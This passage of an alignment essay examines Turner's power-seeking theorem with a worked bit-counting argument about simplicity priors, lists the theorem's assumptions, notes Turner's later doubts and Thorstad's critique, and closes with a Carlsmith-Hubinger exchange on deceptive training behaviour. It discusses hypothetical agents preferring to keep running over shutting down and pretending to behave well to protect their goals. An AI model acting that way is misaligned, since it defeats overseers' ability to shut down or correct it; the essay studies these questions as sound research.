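It builds on a theorem that Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a machine can shut down immediately, which leads to outcome S, or keep running and later choose between outcomes X and Y. A goal gives these outcomes the scores 3, 2 and 1 in some order, so there are six possible goals. S scores highest under two of them, and X or Y scores highest under the other four, so the best plan under those four is to keep running. The split is the same for any three different scores, because shutting down leads to only one outcome and running allows a choice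 of two.

Now take any goal that gives S the highest score. If we swap the scores of S and X, we get a goal that favours keeping the machine running. The new goal can consist of the old one plus an instruction to swap the two outcomes. If this instruction takes c bits, the new goal is at most c bits longer than the old one. Different old goals also give different new ones, so under a simplicity prior

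P(the goal favours running) ≥ 2^-c × P(the goal favours shutting down).

The shortest goal that favours keeping options open therefore can't be much longer than the shortest goal that doesn't. Two bits are enough to name each of three outcomes, so a swap could take four bits to name two outcomes and five more to specify the exchange. This makes c, the limit on the extra length, equal to 9, so goals that favour running are at least 1/512 as likely as goals that favour shutting down. With 20-bit names, c would be 45 and the guarantee would be almost worthless. Turner argues that c can often stay small, because a short program can search for a suitable swap instead of listing every change.

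He also considers the lower limit very loose, because many swaps may work and some goals that favour seeking resources are already short. "Maximize paperclips" would be one of them if the low estimate is right. But swaps that take a similar number of bits can also replace a goal that favours staying on with one that favours shutting down, so shortness alone can't rule out either kind of goal.

The theorem holds only under strong assumptions. The agent must follow the best possible plan for its goal, and it must be able to observe its world completely. That world must have finitely many states. The options available after one action must include a copy of the options available after another, so that outcomes can be swapped. The result also applies only to particular choices, so it doesn't imply that an agent will seek resources at every opportunity.

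What a goal can score also matters. If goals can assign any number to any complete history of the agent's actions, then every way of behaving is best for some goal, and counting goals no longer shows a tendency to keep options open. The paperclip goal scores histories, but it depends only on how many paperclips exist and for how long. Most arbitrary goals about histories have no such regularity and would take far more bits to specify.

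*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* weakens some of these assumptions. It considers agents that observe only part of their environment and don't always choose optimally, and argues that an agent can tend to seek power simply because it is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. Turner has since written that his original argument about short goals is technically correct but practically irrelevant to AI alignment. That argument treats a reward function as the agent's goal, but he thinks rewards mainly adjust the network's parameters during training.

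### From possible goals to likely ones

If the paperclip goal takes 40 bits, a highly capable agent could have it, because Bostrom's exception for goals too large to store would not apply. This shows only that such an agent is possible. To show that training is likely to produce one, we would also need to know how training favors some goals over others, and how many other goals it could produce.

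A short goal can still be very unlikely. If each goal of length L bits has a probability of 2^-L, a 40-bit goal has a probability of about one in a trillion. Someone who expects paperclips in particular needs a reason to think that training makes that goal much more likely, for example that the agent works in a paperclip factory. Someone who expects only that the agent will have some worthless goal can add up the probabilities of a vast number of goals, so the length of the paperclip goal matters very little.

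The same distinction applies to arguments about power seeking. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what theorems like Turner's imply about the likelihood that AI will soon threaten humanity's existence. A theorem about most possible goals implies something about likely goals only if we also know how likely training is to produce each goal.

A goal's connection to training could matter more than a few bits of length, as with gold coins and hydrogen. Carlsmith mentions that concepts important in training may be easier to turn into goals. But this would also make the training goal and reward easier to refer to, so it doesn't clearly favour deceptive agents.

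A strong preference for short goals could remove an agent's reason to be deceptive. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and knows that training will keep replacing its goal with shorter ones. Carlsmith argues that this agent may have no reason to pretend, because behaving well would no longer protect its goal. Hubinger replied that the agent could think it might turn out to be the model that training selects, and so should behave as that model would. Carlsmith doesn't see why an agent would think this if it could tell that a simpler goal was available.
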